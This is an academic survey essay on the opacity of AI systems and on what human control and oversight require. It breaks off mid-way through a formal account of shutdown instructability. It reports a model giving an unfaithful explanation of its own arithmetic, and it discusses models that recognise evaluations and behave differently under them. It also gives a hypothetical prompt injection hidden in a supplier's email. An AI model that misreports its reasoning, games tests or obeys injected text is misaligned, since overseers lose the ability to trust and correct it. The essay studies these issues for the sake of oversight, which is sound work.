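# Opacity, Inscrutability and Human Control of AI Systems

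## What makes an AI system opaque to the people responsible for it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot find out how or why it does what it does. The idea entered the philosophy of science through work on computer simulations, whose steps are too fast and too many for any scientist to follow. Lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists have since applied it to software that scores borrowers, steers drones or answers questions in ordinary English, which they often call a "black box". They do not all mean the same thing by opacity. Most of the present concern is about neural networks and starts with how people make them.

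### How training produces opacity

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, but they make neural networks differently. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) outlines the procedure. The designers first choose an architecture, which consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a factor called a weight, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The architecture does not set the values of the weights, which usually start out random. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, has many billions of weights.

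The designers also choose a loss function, which is a formula for how wrong an answer is. If the network's output for an example x is f(x) and the right answer is y, one common choice is the squared error, (f(x) − y)². A learning algorithm called gradient descent then works through many examples and repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Each step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the average loss, ∇L lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The designers then test the network on examples they held back from training. They accept it if it does well. Otherwise they change the settings and train again.

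Nobody in this procedure writes a rule for getting from a question to an answer, or has to know what any particular weight is for. The final test measures how often the network is right. The network's makers can print out every weight, but a single weight means nothing apart from the others it works with.

Stein and Raidl distinguish "prediction opacity", not knowing what patterns a trained network has learned, from "learning opacity", not knowing how training led to them. Learning opacity is perhaps more surprising, since designers can record every weight at every step. Yet researchers are still trying to explain training phenomena such as "grokking", where a network begins to do well on new examples long after it has mastered the ones it trained on. Stein and Raidl trace the difficulty to features that training shares with complex systems in nature. A small difference in the starting weights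 can lead to a very different network, each adjustment depends on where earlier ones left the weights, and the process is sensitive to the training data. Designers could not remove these features without changing how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be irreducible. But such features don't rule out all understanding, since the weather is also sensitive to small differences and full of feedback, and meteorologists understand a good deal about it in outline.

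*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any working. Anthropic had trained the model on text and had given it no routine for arithmetic. The researchers found that the model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other worked out only its last digit (6 and 9 make a number ending in 5). Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the one. A developer who relied on that reply would have been wrong about how the model did the sum.

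*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a technical account of work in interpretability, the research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that analysing a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, and even then the method captured only a fraction of the computation.

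### Opaque to whom, and when

The sum was opaque to Anthropic's staff until they traced it, and it is much less opaque to them now. It remains opaque to a user who has never heard of the research. The most cited definition of opacity allows for both facts. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person X at a time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) His example is a mathematical proof, in which one reader may count a step as a necessary part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to state. He reserves a stronger term, "essentially" opaque, for processes whose relevant elements X could never know, given X's nature.

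How opaque a system is depends partly on who is trying to understand it and how much time they have. Greif argues in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that it also depends on what people already know about the system and what they want from it. According to a 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, neither users nor engineers can currently survey the steps behind a language model's output in real time. That leaves open what an engineer could reconstruct in a month. The same system may therefore be more opaque to a doctor who must make a decision this afternoon than to a researcher with funding to study it.

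The definition's weak point is the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through* that it creates a dilemma. If a scientist divides a computation into a few large pieces, they are plainly relevant, but the scientist can know them all, so the process is not opaque. If the scientist divides it into single additions, no human can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. The same dilemma applies to neural networks. Everyone can follow a description in which a question goes in and an answer comes out, but nobody needs a list of several billion multiplications. In the case of the sum, the researchers wanted a division at a useful middle level, which they had to discover because no designer had put it there.

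Beisbart also rejects letting each person's interests determine what is relevant, because a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who stopped caring about it. It seems better to tie relevance to the person's task, so that a system is opaque to someone who cannot find out something about its workings that matters to their task. The system can then remain opaque to an inspector who has lost interest, because they still have to inspect it. This definition is narrower than Humphreys's basic one, which also covers mere ignorance. By his definition, a washing machine is opaque to an owner who could read the manual but hasn't.

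### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

An AI system can be opaque for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine "thinks"* makes the standard distinction between three sources of opacity. As *Data over dialogue* (2025) restates them, the first is intentional concealment, where a developer keeps the training data, the algorithm or other components inside the organisation. The second is technical illiteracy, where a person has access but lacks the training to understand what they see. The third is a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning, which works with a great many variables at once, and the way people reason.

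When a bank's model turns down a loan application, three obstacles can keep the applicant from learning why. The bank may refuse to disclose the model, she may be unable to read it, and even an expert who can read it may be unable to explain the refusal. A court could order disclosure and she could hire an expert, but neither step would remove the third obstacle. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) adds that people sometimes have good reason for secrecy, and proposes building systems that can explain themselves as a remedy for the second and third obstacles. The false account of the sum shows one way that remedy can go wrong.

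*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* notes that Burrell did not define opacity. Her third source of it is a variant of what Humphreys had in mind, and it is also the one that gives machine learning its special reputation for opacity. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, adapt her scheme to make that point. Firms kept secrets and officials used jargon long before anyone trained a neural network, so in their view neither problem is peculiar to algorithms. (They reserve the word "opacity" for undisclosed workings, a narrower use than the one adopted here.) They argue that machine learning is set apart partly by its "inscrutability", meaning that the rules behind a decision are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection and resist comprehension", which can be true even when the rules are fully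 disclosed.

Selbst and Barocas use a modest test for inscrutability, which is whether a person can work out the right output from the inputs in their head, or at least say how changing one input would change the result. If a credit score rises by two points for every extra thousand dollars of income, anyone can do this. It gets harder if the size of the effect varies with income, and harder still if more income sometimes lowers the score or the score jumps at arbitrary thresholds. It becomes hopeless when several hundred variables interact in this way. Selbst and Barocas also mention that a network may form its own features that people have no words for. This difficulty is central for language models, but they could set it aside because human experts had chosen the inputs to most of the credit models they were discussing, such as length of employment.

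Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutability from "nonintuitiveness". They borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people according to the fruit they eat for breakfast. Such a rule could be simple enough for a child to apply, and we still wouldn't know why it worked. A full description of the rule may therefore do little to help someone judge whether a decision was fair or sound. Selbst and Barocas think that judging the rule requires looking at how people developed the model and at the records they kept of that process.

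### Kroll's objection

Kroll (2018) goes further in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, arguing that no system is wholly inscrutable. He says that people who call a system inscrutable make a category error, because they look for understanding in the machinery instead of looking to the people who built it and put it to use. Every system in use is there because somebody judged it fit for some purpose, and others can ask for that person's reasons. They can ask what the requirements were, who set them, which alternatives the designers rejected, and how the designers know that the system meets the requirements in practice. Outsiders can also learn a great deal by measuring a system's inputs and outputs. Kroll's example is COMPAS, a risk score used in American bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly predicted re-arrest nearly twice as often for black arrestees as for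 white arrestees.

Kroll considers it an excuse when a company says that nobody can understand its system. He argues that complexity is also a choice, since aircraft contain very complex systems and their makers still give robust guarantees of safety. A firm that applies a learning algorithm to data without asking what the result is supposed to capture has created its own barrier to understanding, and Kroll calls this malpractice.

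Much of this objection seems right. A bank that cannot explain a refusal still decided to let the model refuse people, and the model's inscrutability does not excuse that decision. But the objection shows that someone is answerable for the system, not that they know how it works. Kroll's design records are most informative where designers worked from a specification, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of adding in two streams did not come from one. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the more general point that people may not even know which parts of a trained system come from human decisions and which from statistical patterns in the data. Kroll concedes that audits can never guarantee a full account of a system's mechanisms.

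### The people to whom a system may be opaque

Opacity depends on the person and the task. The person affected, such as a refused borrower or a passer-by injured by a delivery drone, usually has the least access to the system, and needs to contest a decision or claim compensation. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) examines cases of harm involving drones, cleaning robots and robots in schools. Under the usual rules, the injured party has to prove a fault or a defect and connect it to the harm. The paper deliberately assumes the best case, in which the defendant cooperates and hands over documentation, training data and logs, and concludes that proof is still hard enough to justify easing the burden of proof on victims.

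A user, such as a doctor who consults a diagnostic program, mainly needs to know when to trust the output. She can often ignore it, but she rarely has any say in how the system works.

The other people on the list are overseers, whose job is to check and correct the system. The developer trains the system and has the most access to it, so if it is opaque to the developer, the reason is mostly complexity. An outside evaluator tests the system independently and may have the same expertise, but sees only as much as the developer allows. A regulator sets and enforces rules for many systems and may face every obstacle at once, along with a shortage of staff. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which extends Burrell's approach to government, gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, where more than 1,250 devices overwhelm the capacity to review them.

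When a system is opaque only to the borrower, somebody else can examine it on her behalf. If it is opaque even to its developer, evaluators and regulators cannot get an explanation from the developer, who does not have one. It is unclear how much this matters. Physicists have long relied on Monte Carlo simulations, which use repeated random sampling, and Crooked Timber describes some that were inscrutable in practice but that physicists used anyway. But controlling a system requires more than getting good results from it, if control means being able to set goals for it and reliably get them met, and to correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Does a system's opacity to its overseers mean that they do not control it?

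## Levels of opacity and the rival ways of dividing them

The answer may depend on what kind of opacity the overseers face. Philosophers, computer scientists and political theorists have classified opacity in at least six ways. Their schemes disagree partly because they serve different purposes, such as explaining scientific results, protecting privacy or comparing regulators.

Five cases make the schemes easier to compare. A bank scores loan applicants with a short formula that it keeps secret. A neural network with millions of weights sorts X-ray images into healthy and suspect. A large language model works through a problem in written text, called its visible reasoning, before it answers. A similar model works through the problem internally and writes only the answer. A finance ministry with several thousand officials prepares a budget for its minister to sign. The minister is the overseer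 in this last case. In the other four, the overseer is an outside examiner with the right training who starts without access to the system but may be able to get it.

### Opacity that no effort could remove

Humphreys kept the term "essentially opaque" for processes whose relevant elements a person could not know, but "could not" is ambiguous. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, point out that if it means logical impossibility, little is essentially opaque, because there is no contradiction in a person checking a trillion multiplications. If it means that human nature rules out such knowledge, the definition needs a theory of human nature. They settle for a common-sense reading, on which people have limited time, space and mental capacity, and a process is essentially opaque if nobody could check it within those limits. Greif similarly reads the term as a limit on real knowers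 in real conditions.

On this reading the X-ray classifier is essentially opaque and the loan formula is not, since anyone who obtained the formula could read it. But it matters whether the knower may use instruments. Humphreys once compared the limits of human memory and speed with our inability to see atoms, yet people have learned a great deal about atoms by building instruments. Almost every large computation is essentially opaque to one unaided person. Fewer are essentially opaque to an institute with computers, interpretability tools and a few hundred staff, though nobody knows how many fewer. Since overseers are usually institutions, a system's essential opacity to a human being is a less serious problem for oversight than it sounds.

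Durán and Formanek also change what the person has to know. Humphreys refers to the relevant elements of a process, while they refer to the steps of a justification, meaning the argument that leads to a result. A person may lack access to these steps, for instance because the computer discards them too quickly, or she may have access but be unable to survey them, meaning check each one in a finite time. Their definition joins the two conditions with "and", but their discussion treats either failure as enough for opacity. What counts as a step depends on what she already knows. Someone who understands how a basic adding circuit works can treat its whole operation as a single step, and an expert could in this way follow a very simple program down to the hardware.

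This version separates two of the five cases. The examiner lacks access to the loan formula, while she can have full access to the classifier and still be unable to survey it. It also has a consequence for language models. Suppose a model writes a mathematical proof. Nobody can follow the multiplications that produced the text, but a mathematician can check the proof, and the theorem needs no other justification. Suppose the same model then advises a bank to refuse a loan and gives three paragraphs of reasons. The reasons may be good but have little to do with how the model arrived at its advice, as with the model that described carrying the one. An examiner who only wants to know whether this refusal was justified can check the reasons. If she wants to know how the model will treat the next applicant, she needs to know whether those reasons influenced its advice.

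Durán and Formanek were themselves trying to show that scientists can trust simulations they cannot survey, provided that the simulations are reliable.

Crooked Timber restates Humphreys's idea with a different emphasis, defining opacity as the inability of a decision-maker or responsible agent to survey, in a timely manner, the steps from a known input to a desirable output. The post sets aside whether the obstacle is physical or merely not worth the effort of overcoming. The finance ministry easily counts as opaque under this definition, because the minister could probably have officials reconstruct any one revenue forecast in a month, but she has to sign the budget on Friday.

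In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel argues that the real obstacle to understanding a program is its size and complexity, not its speed. She observes that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast for anyone to follow, yet a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. She seems right about an accident investigator, who has months. But an official who can block a payment only until it clears has little use for even a perfect explanation a week later.

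### Different parts of the machinery

Creel wrote for scientists who need to explain their results and to catch errors that come from the computing itself. Her opening example is the Large Hadron Collider, where software discards all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. When physicists there considered handing the sorting to neural networks, some called the prospect a nightmare, because they would no longer be able to check why the software threw a collision away. She deliberately leaves out secrecy and lack of expertise, and divides what remains by asking what a skilled person knows about the system:

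- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, in the sense of the general rules that take it from input to output.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

A person can have any of these without the others. Climate modellers write their own code, but over the years they add patches that make the model work without a principled justification, until it is unclear what algorithm the model as a whole follows. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate, but still found coding errors when they compared the results. In balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics, which reading the code would not reveal.

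The X-ray classifier mainly lacks functional transparency. Its makers know the learning algorithm, and with enough patience they could trace each neuron's response to a given image, but they still would not know what procedure the network had learned for telling healthy lungs from suspect ones. Creel adds that following one path through a program does not make the program transparent, since that path may be an easy one. This warning matters to overseers because developers often explain a system by explaining one of its decisions.

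In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) asks which features of a network make it opaque. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. He calls it training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its parameters (the numbers set by training, such as weights) came from the training data. Other writers had attributed opacity to five properties of networks: their size, their use of continuous quantities, their nonlinearity, their reliance on internal variables with no defined meaning, and their training in small batches of examples.

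He takes a model that everyone considers transparent, adds one of the five properties and checks whether the model becomes opaque. He starts from two simple models, a small decision tree and a naive Bayes classifier. The tree is a set of nested if-then rules. The classifier estimates separately how strongly each feature, such as a word in a review, counts for or against an answer, and then combines the estimates.

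Continuous quantities do not by themselves make a model inference-opaque, because naive Bayes works with probabilities and people follow it without trouble. Nonlinearity does not either, since small decision trees and tax systems with thresholds are nonlinear and people can follow them. A small number of internal variables is also manageable. Physicists, for example, treat mass as a variable in its own right even though they can calculate it from volume and density. But no reader could follow a decision tree with a million nested conditions, or a naive Bayes classifier that weighed a million words. Søgaard concludes that size is enough to cause inference-opacity, and he has found no example of a small model that is inference-opaque.

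Training in batches causes training-opacity when the result depends on the order of the batches. Batch training alone is not enough, because some algorithms learn step by step and still provably reach the same result in any order. A model's size does not cause training-opacity. Even in an enormous naive Bayes classifier, each parameter is a simple statistic that anyone could recompute from the data. But a network with only two weights would be training-opaque if it had learned from millions of examples in a random order that nobody recorded.

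The conclusion about size needs a qualification as well. A telephone directory with a billion entries is very large, but it is obvious why it gives the number it does for any name. What defeats the reader is size that no short description can replace. Søgaard's own proposal for reducing inference-opacity fits this better than his slogan does. He suggests looking for a smaller model that summarises the large one, by minimising

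Σᵢ ℓ(aᵢ, oᵢ) + λk

Here oᵢ is the large model's output on example i, aᵢ is the summary's output, ℓ measures the difference between them, k is the number of nonzero parameters in the summary, and λ sets the penalty for size. A higher λ gives a shorter summary that misrepresents the model more often, so a faithful summary may be too long to read. Søgaard mentions methods that remove 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of performance, but a network that began with a million would still have 50,000. The formula also compares outputs only on the chosen examples, so a summary can score well and still be wrong about rare inputs, which are often the ones an overseer worries about.

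The remedy for training-opacity is a complete record of the training, but here too someone can have the record without understanding it. Søgaard calculates that a history of m batches and n parameters contains at least m × n² interactions to summarise, which comes to 10¹⁸ with a million of each. Stein and Raidl call this problem learning opacity.

### Different questions about the same system

Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, argue that Burrell and Creel both focus too narrowly on a system's inner workings, when people outside computer science may want to know something else. Neuroscientists who study vision sometimes find a neural network more transparent than a list of rules, because the network shows how something built a little like a brain could perform a visual task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how a mutation causes a disease may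 find a short decision tree just as opaque as a network, because neither describes the biological mechanism.

They therefore begin with the person's purpose and distinguish three forms of opacity. Access opacity is difficulty in getting at the training data, the learning procedure or the finished model because of secrecy, lack of skill or complexity. Semantic opacity is the inability to attach meaning to what the system has stored or to its inferences. Link opacity arises when scientists use a system to model a phenomenon but cannot learn from it about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind that phenomenon. The three are logically independent, though access opacity can cause the other two.

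Link opacity can remain even after full disclosure. If the bank publishes its formula and it deducts points for certain postcodes, everyone will understand the formula, but perhaps nobody will know why those postcodes predict default. This is close to what Selbst and Barocas call nonintuitiveness. But the missing knowledge is about borrowers, so the examiner should seek it from an economist. On the definition adopted here, opacity concerns a system's workings, so link opacity is a related but separate problem.

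Facchini and Termine say link opacity arises because machine learning finds correlations. In their example, it can be used to answer "what if I see salt in the water?" but not "what if I add salt?" This account fits the X-ray classifier but fits language models less well, because they readily generate claims about causes and mechanisms, whether or not those claims are correct.

Andrada, Clowes and Smart note in *Varieties of Transparency* that philosophers of technology also use "transparent" in another sense, to describe a tool that its user stops noticing while focusing on the task. A navigation app can be transparent in this sense to a driver who has no idea how it chooses a route.

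In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) distinguishes three levels of opacity for yet another purpose, to find out whether people can give the justifications that privacy law demands. Opacity is "shallow" when the people affected do not know how a system reached its output but the institution that uses it could find out. It is "standard" when the experts do not know either, which he regards as a product of machine learning. It is "deep" when the experts cannot possibly know. The line between standard and deep opacity is not entirely clear, because Müller says in one place that standard opacity persists even after research and in another that an expert can overcome it.

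His argument for the deep level is about anonymised data. Before an organisation publishes records without names, it should ask whether anyone could identify the people in them. Its analysts can say what a particular method would reveal, but not what future methods will reveal or what someone will learn by combining the records with others. A person's nationality may reveal very little, unless nobody else in the records shares it. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to identify people in released records that organisations considered anonymous.

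In the paper's abstract, however, Müller defines deep opacity as the inability to know what "the system might do". The argument about data carries over to a model's behaviour to some extent, because an examiner can try the prompts and tools that exist today but not those invented later. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* makes the related point that tests can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. In both cases people want an assurance about an open-ended list of future uses.

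However, a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or restrict what it has access to, whereas nobody can recall a published dataset. This difference is much smaller if the company has published the model's weights. Models also vary greatly in their range of possible behaviour. The X-ray classifier can only output one of two labels, so it is easy to say what it might do, even if nobody can say why. A language model that can write and run programs can do far more.

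Müller's own remedies also weaken the claim of impossibility. One is differential privacy, in which statisticians add carefully measured noise to published results so that no method, including those not yet invented, can recover an individual's data from them. People can therefore know something about future methods if they design for it in advance. It is much harder to get the same assurance by inspecting an existing dataset or model built without such a guarantee.

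### Systems that react to being examined

The schemes so far treat the system as something that stays the same while people study it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* drops that assumption. The paper compares six ways of governing AI or, in one case, nuclear material, and finds six forms of opacity. Four of them do not depend on any reaction from whoever is under examination:

- Proprietary opacity is ordinary secrecy. The example is COMPAS, whose formula any trained reviewer could assess if trade-secret law did not protect it.
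- Complexity opacity arises when there is too much for a regulator to review, even if each item is manageable.
- Regulatory opacity arises when technical committees turn a legal word such as "fairness" into an engineering standard, and its meaning changes or gets lost on the way.
- Epistemic opacity is the lack of any suitable method of verification. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but an AI model's capabilities offer nothing similar to count.

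The remaining two forms are adversarial and self-referential opacity. Opacity is adversarial when a system detects that it is being evaluated and changes its behaviour, so the results may not show how it acts elsewhere. This requires evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which recent models have to a considerable degree. Opacity is self-referential when those being examined also design the examination, run it and interpret the results. The paper's example is AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, under which the companies set their own standards and judge whether they have met them. The idea extends to a company that uses a model to write or grade tests of that same model.

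According to the paper, disclosure helps with at least some of the first four forms of opacity but not with the last two. The paper ranks all six by how far the system's capabilities exceed the overseer's. The evidence for this order is thin. One analyst rated only six cases, and the arrangements for the most capable systems were also the youngest and weakest institutions, so the paper offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

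The distinction between systems that adapt to inspection and systems that don't is still valuable, but it is less clear that adversarial opacity belongs near the top of a ranking of opacity. Suppose an engine controller has a line of code that makes the engine run cleanly whenever the car is on a test stand. The controller reacts to being examined, but anyone who can read the code will find the line. Access to a language model's weights helps less, because nobody can yet read them that way. Adversarial behaviour defeats disclosure only when the system is also inscrutable, so it is better to think of it as making inscrutability worse.

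Self-referential opacity depends on who examines a system, so it can affect even the simplest one. A bank creates it by auditing its own ten-line formula and publishing only the verdict, and a law requiring an outside auditor would remove it. That remedy becomes harder to apply if only another copy of a model can test the model.

### The five cases compared

The table places each case in each scheme. Several entries stretch a scheme beyond its original purpose, most obviously those for the ministry.

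| Scheme | Secret loan formula | Image classifier | Model with visible reasoning | Model without visible reasoning | Finance ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humphreys | Opaque, but not essentially | Essentially opaque to an unaided person | Essentially opaque to an unaided person | Essentially opaque to an unaided person | Essentially opaque to one minister, if every official's step is relevant |
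| Durán and Formanek | No access to the steps | Access, but no way to survey them | Written argument open to survey, computation not | Often no argument to survey | Open to survey where officials recorded their reasons |
| Creel | Outside the scheme, which omits secrecy | Functional opacity | Functional opacity | Functional opacity | By analogy, run opacity where files are incomplete |
| Søgaard | Neither form, once disclosed | Inference- and training-opaque | Inference- and training-opaque | Inference- and training-opaque | Both forms, in each official |
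| Facchini and Termine | Access opacity, perhaps link opacity | Access, semantic and link opacity | Access opacity; semantic opacity, less if the text is faithful | Access and semantic opacity | Access opacity |
| Müller | Shallow | Standard | Standard; deep, if the idea extends to behaviour | Standard; deep, if the idea extends to behaviour | Shallow for citizens; no level fits the minister |
| *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* | Proprietary | Complexity | Complexity; adversarial if it reacts to tests | Complexity; adversarial if it reacts to tests | Complexity; self-referential if it audits itself |

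The accounts differ most on the ministry. Müller ties standard opacity to machine learning, so his account doesn't cover an institution that its own head can't understand. Søgaard thinks people are opaque in both of his senses, since nobody can read a doctor's reasons off her brain or reconstruct the experiences that formed her judgment. By that standard, the ministry's several thousand officials are all opaque. For Durán and Formanek, the officials' minds matter less, provided the file contains an argument the minister can check.

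Most of the schemes classify the two language models the same way, and a scheme based only on weights and computations cannot distinguish them, even though one writes out its reasoning. An examiner would much prefer that model, because she can check its written reasoning for mistakes and signs of bad intentions. How much this helps depends on whether the text reflects what the model is actually doing, which has to be measured.

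An overseer choosing between these schemes can keep the distinctions between kinds of opacity that would change what she does next. This adapts a test from Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), who propose in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that researchers should distinguish two AI systems when, and only when, the technical difference between them changes the consequences for public values such as accountability.

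It matters who finds a system opaque, because a person can demand an explanation only from somebody who has one. It also matters what question the person needs to answer. A hospital that wants to know how often a classifier misses a tumour can count its mistakes without looking inside it. If the hospital wants to know whether the classifier will cope with images from a new scanner, counting past mistakes may not be enough. Knowing all of a system's rules can also leave a question open. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a hand-coded rule that denies benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months. Everyone can read the rule, but it may discriminate against women who have taken maternity leave, and officials would discover this only by looking at the people to whom they apply it.

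It is probably more useful to classify opacity by how much effort it takes to find out how a system works than to divide it into essential and ordinary kinds. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) sorts opacity by its source on the grounds that the best way to achieve transparency varies. The effort required also varies. A court order may be enough to reveal the loan formula, while a language model requires slow and partial tracing like that done by Anthropic's researchers. Hand-written software can also be hard to understand, since thousands of interacting rules can exceed what any person can grasp. An overseer with the resources to investigate only fifty decisions out of a million knows no more about the workings behind the rest than if they were essentially opaque to her.

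How much she can learn from a system's answers depends on whether the system adapts to inspection. The loan formula gives an application the same score whether it comes from a customer or an auditor, so each test tells her something about ordinary use. If a language model can recognise a test, a thousand more like it may only make her more certain of how the model behaves when tested. She would do better to make the tests harder to tell apart from ordinary use, or to look for evidence inside the model. The minister has a similar problem, because officials who know an audit is coming can tidy their files.

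## What control means and what an overseer must know to have it

A system can be under someone's control in one sense but not in another. For example, suppose a hotel chain uses an AI agent, a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions, to buy its supplies. The agent compares suppliers, negotiates by email and places orders. The payment system rejects any order above €5,000 and stops paying once a month's orders reach €200,000. Auditors check a sample of the orders each month, and the finance director can switch the agent off whenever she likes. But nobody, including the agent's developer, can explain why it prefers one supplier to another.

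She knows the maximum the agent can spend in a month, which is a kind of control. But she bought the agent to keep the hotels supplied at a good price, and the cap doesn't ensure that.

### Getting the goals one has set

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who write about losing control of AI rarely say what control is. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens whatever anyone does. The paper sets no fixed standard of reliability because the tolerable failure rate depends on the goal and the setting.

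On this definition, control depends on whether people get what they want, and dictating what a machine does is at most a means to that. A delivery company controls its deliveries if the parcels arrive on time, even though it does not steer its drivers' trucks. Someone can also control a goal without controlling a smaller goal within it. The finance director might control the total bill but have no say in which suppliers get the business.

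Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control, and opacity can interfere with each of them.

The first is the ability to set goals and change them when they fail. The director has to judge which goals the agent can achieve. She can tell from its record whether a 5% saving on bed linen is realistic, so opacity is not much of a problem for her when the goal is familiar. But if she wants the agent to favour suppliers who treat their workers well, and it has never had to do so, she can't tell from its record whether it would succeed.

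The second is a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Sensing fails when information is missing, biased, too coarse or too late, and a monthly sample of orders is both coarse and late. For the deciding step, Chin and colleagues rely on a theorem published by Conant and Ashby in 1970, which they take to mean that a decision-maker needs a good model of whatever it is trying to influence, which here includes the agent. A good model of an opaque system is still possible, because the model only has to capture the features that matter for control. One such feature could be that the agent pays more when it has less than two days to order. The director can learn this from the invoices without knowing why it is true, but she also won't know when it will stop being true.

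The third requirement is requisite variety, Ashby's principle that a regulator can cancel only as much variation as it can detect and respond to. A heating system that copes with ordinary winters may be too weak for a blizzard. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in operation. The director, for example, has the authority to reverse any order but has time to look at only thirty, so she has much less variety in practice than on paper. Opacity makes this worse because she cannot rule out many kinds of mistake in advance. The off switch gives her one response to all of them, but using it would leave the hotel without clean sheets, so the hotel would not achieve its goal.

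The last requirement is that the goals of a system's parts agree sufficiently with the goals of the whole, at least where they interact. The delivery company needn't care that a driver also wants to learn the guitar. Chin and colleagues are willing to treat an AI system as having goals if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious. Opacity probably undermines this requirement more than the others. An agent that seeks the lowest price and one that seeks the lowest cost over time may place identical orders for a year, and the director cannot tell from those orders which agent she has. Their orders would differ only once a supplier offered very cheap towels that fall apart in the wash.

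She could reduce the danger by tightening the limits, but Chin and colleagues point out that enforcing alignment usually leaves a system less able to deal with events. A €5,000 cap, for example, also prevents the agent from accepting a good offer on a bulk order. By their definition, the director controls her maximum spending, and she controls her hotels' supply as long as the agent and its suppliers keep behaving roughly as they have so far.

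### Preventing failures and reviewing them afterwards

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's use to prevent failures. This is narrower than the ability to set and achieve goals. They use "oversight" for activities that take place afterwards or belong to policy and governance, and that find failures, repair them or give people an incentive to avoid them. They worry that laws and standards call for human oversight without specifying which of these they require.

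The spending cap is control in this narrower sense, and the monthly audit is oversight. The off switch is control only if somebody notices the problem in time to use it. Some arrangements fit either description. If an inspector checks the products at the end of an automated factory line, managers can regard her as overseeing the line or as part of a larger system that controls its own output. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to the managers but want them to say which they chose.

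Limits set in advance can work without a human watching if designers can specify every situation where the limits must apply. Engineers set such limits for fuel injection pumps, which run too fast for anyone to supervise. A spending cap is easy to specify because every order has a price, and it works however opaque the agent is because it acts on the payment. A rule against buying from suppliers who are about to go bankrupt would be much harder to write.

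Oversight depends more on understanding. According to Manheim and Homewood, the overseer generally needs to understand the system's inputs and outputs, its design, its components and how they interact, and how the system responds to different kinds of change. They add that tools for explaining and interpreting AI systems are often critical. This list looks too demanding as a general rule, since the hotel's auditors can spot a duplicate invoice without knowing anything about neural networks. Manheim and Homewood also state the more basic requirement that the overseer be able to detect failures.

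A reviewer might miss a mistake because she was careless or because she lacks the understanding to recognise that type of failure. If she was careless, a second reviewer may catch the mistake, but if she lacks the understanding, adding more reviewers like her will not help. Suppose a supplier charges a normal price but hides a sentence in its emails instructing an AI agent to prefer its products. Ten auditors could read the invoices and find nothing wrong. To find the problem, they would have to know that a language model can mistake text in an email for an instruction, and then check the emails.

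Having a clerk approve each order before it goes out also does little to help if the clerk has no basis for refusing one. Manheim and Homewood say that such a reviewer provides only a veneer of oversight. Reviewing orders afterwards may be enough when mistakes are easy to reverse, as when a bank catches a fraudulent payment in time to cancel it. A later review would let the hotels return unused towels, but it would come too late for two hundred guests who had already spent a night without any.

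### Stopping the system in time

The off switch is the director's strongest power, and it is the one that Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse mathematically. They consider a human who can give an AI system only one instruction, which is to shut down. The system first makes a decision that may affect what the human sees. The human then asks for shutdown or doesn't, and the system decides how to respond. Let H = 0 mean that the human asks for shutdown, and S = 0 that the system really does shut down, along with any other agents it has created. U is the value of the outcome to the human, with zero as a neutral level. Carey and Everitt call a system "shutdown instructable" if its policy, the rule by which it makes its decisions, meets three conditions:

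- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human asks for shutdown, it happens. The "do" extends this to cases in which she would not in fact have asked.
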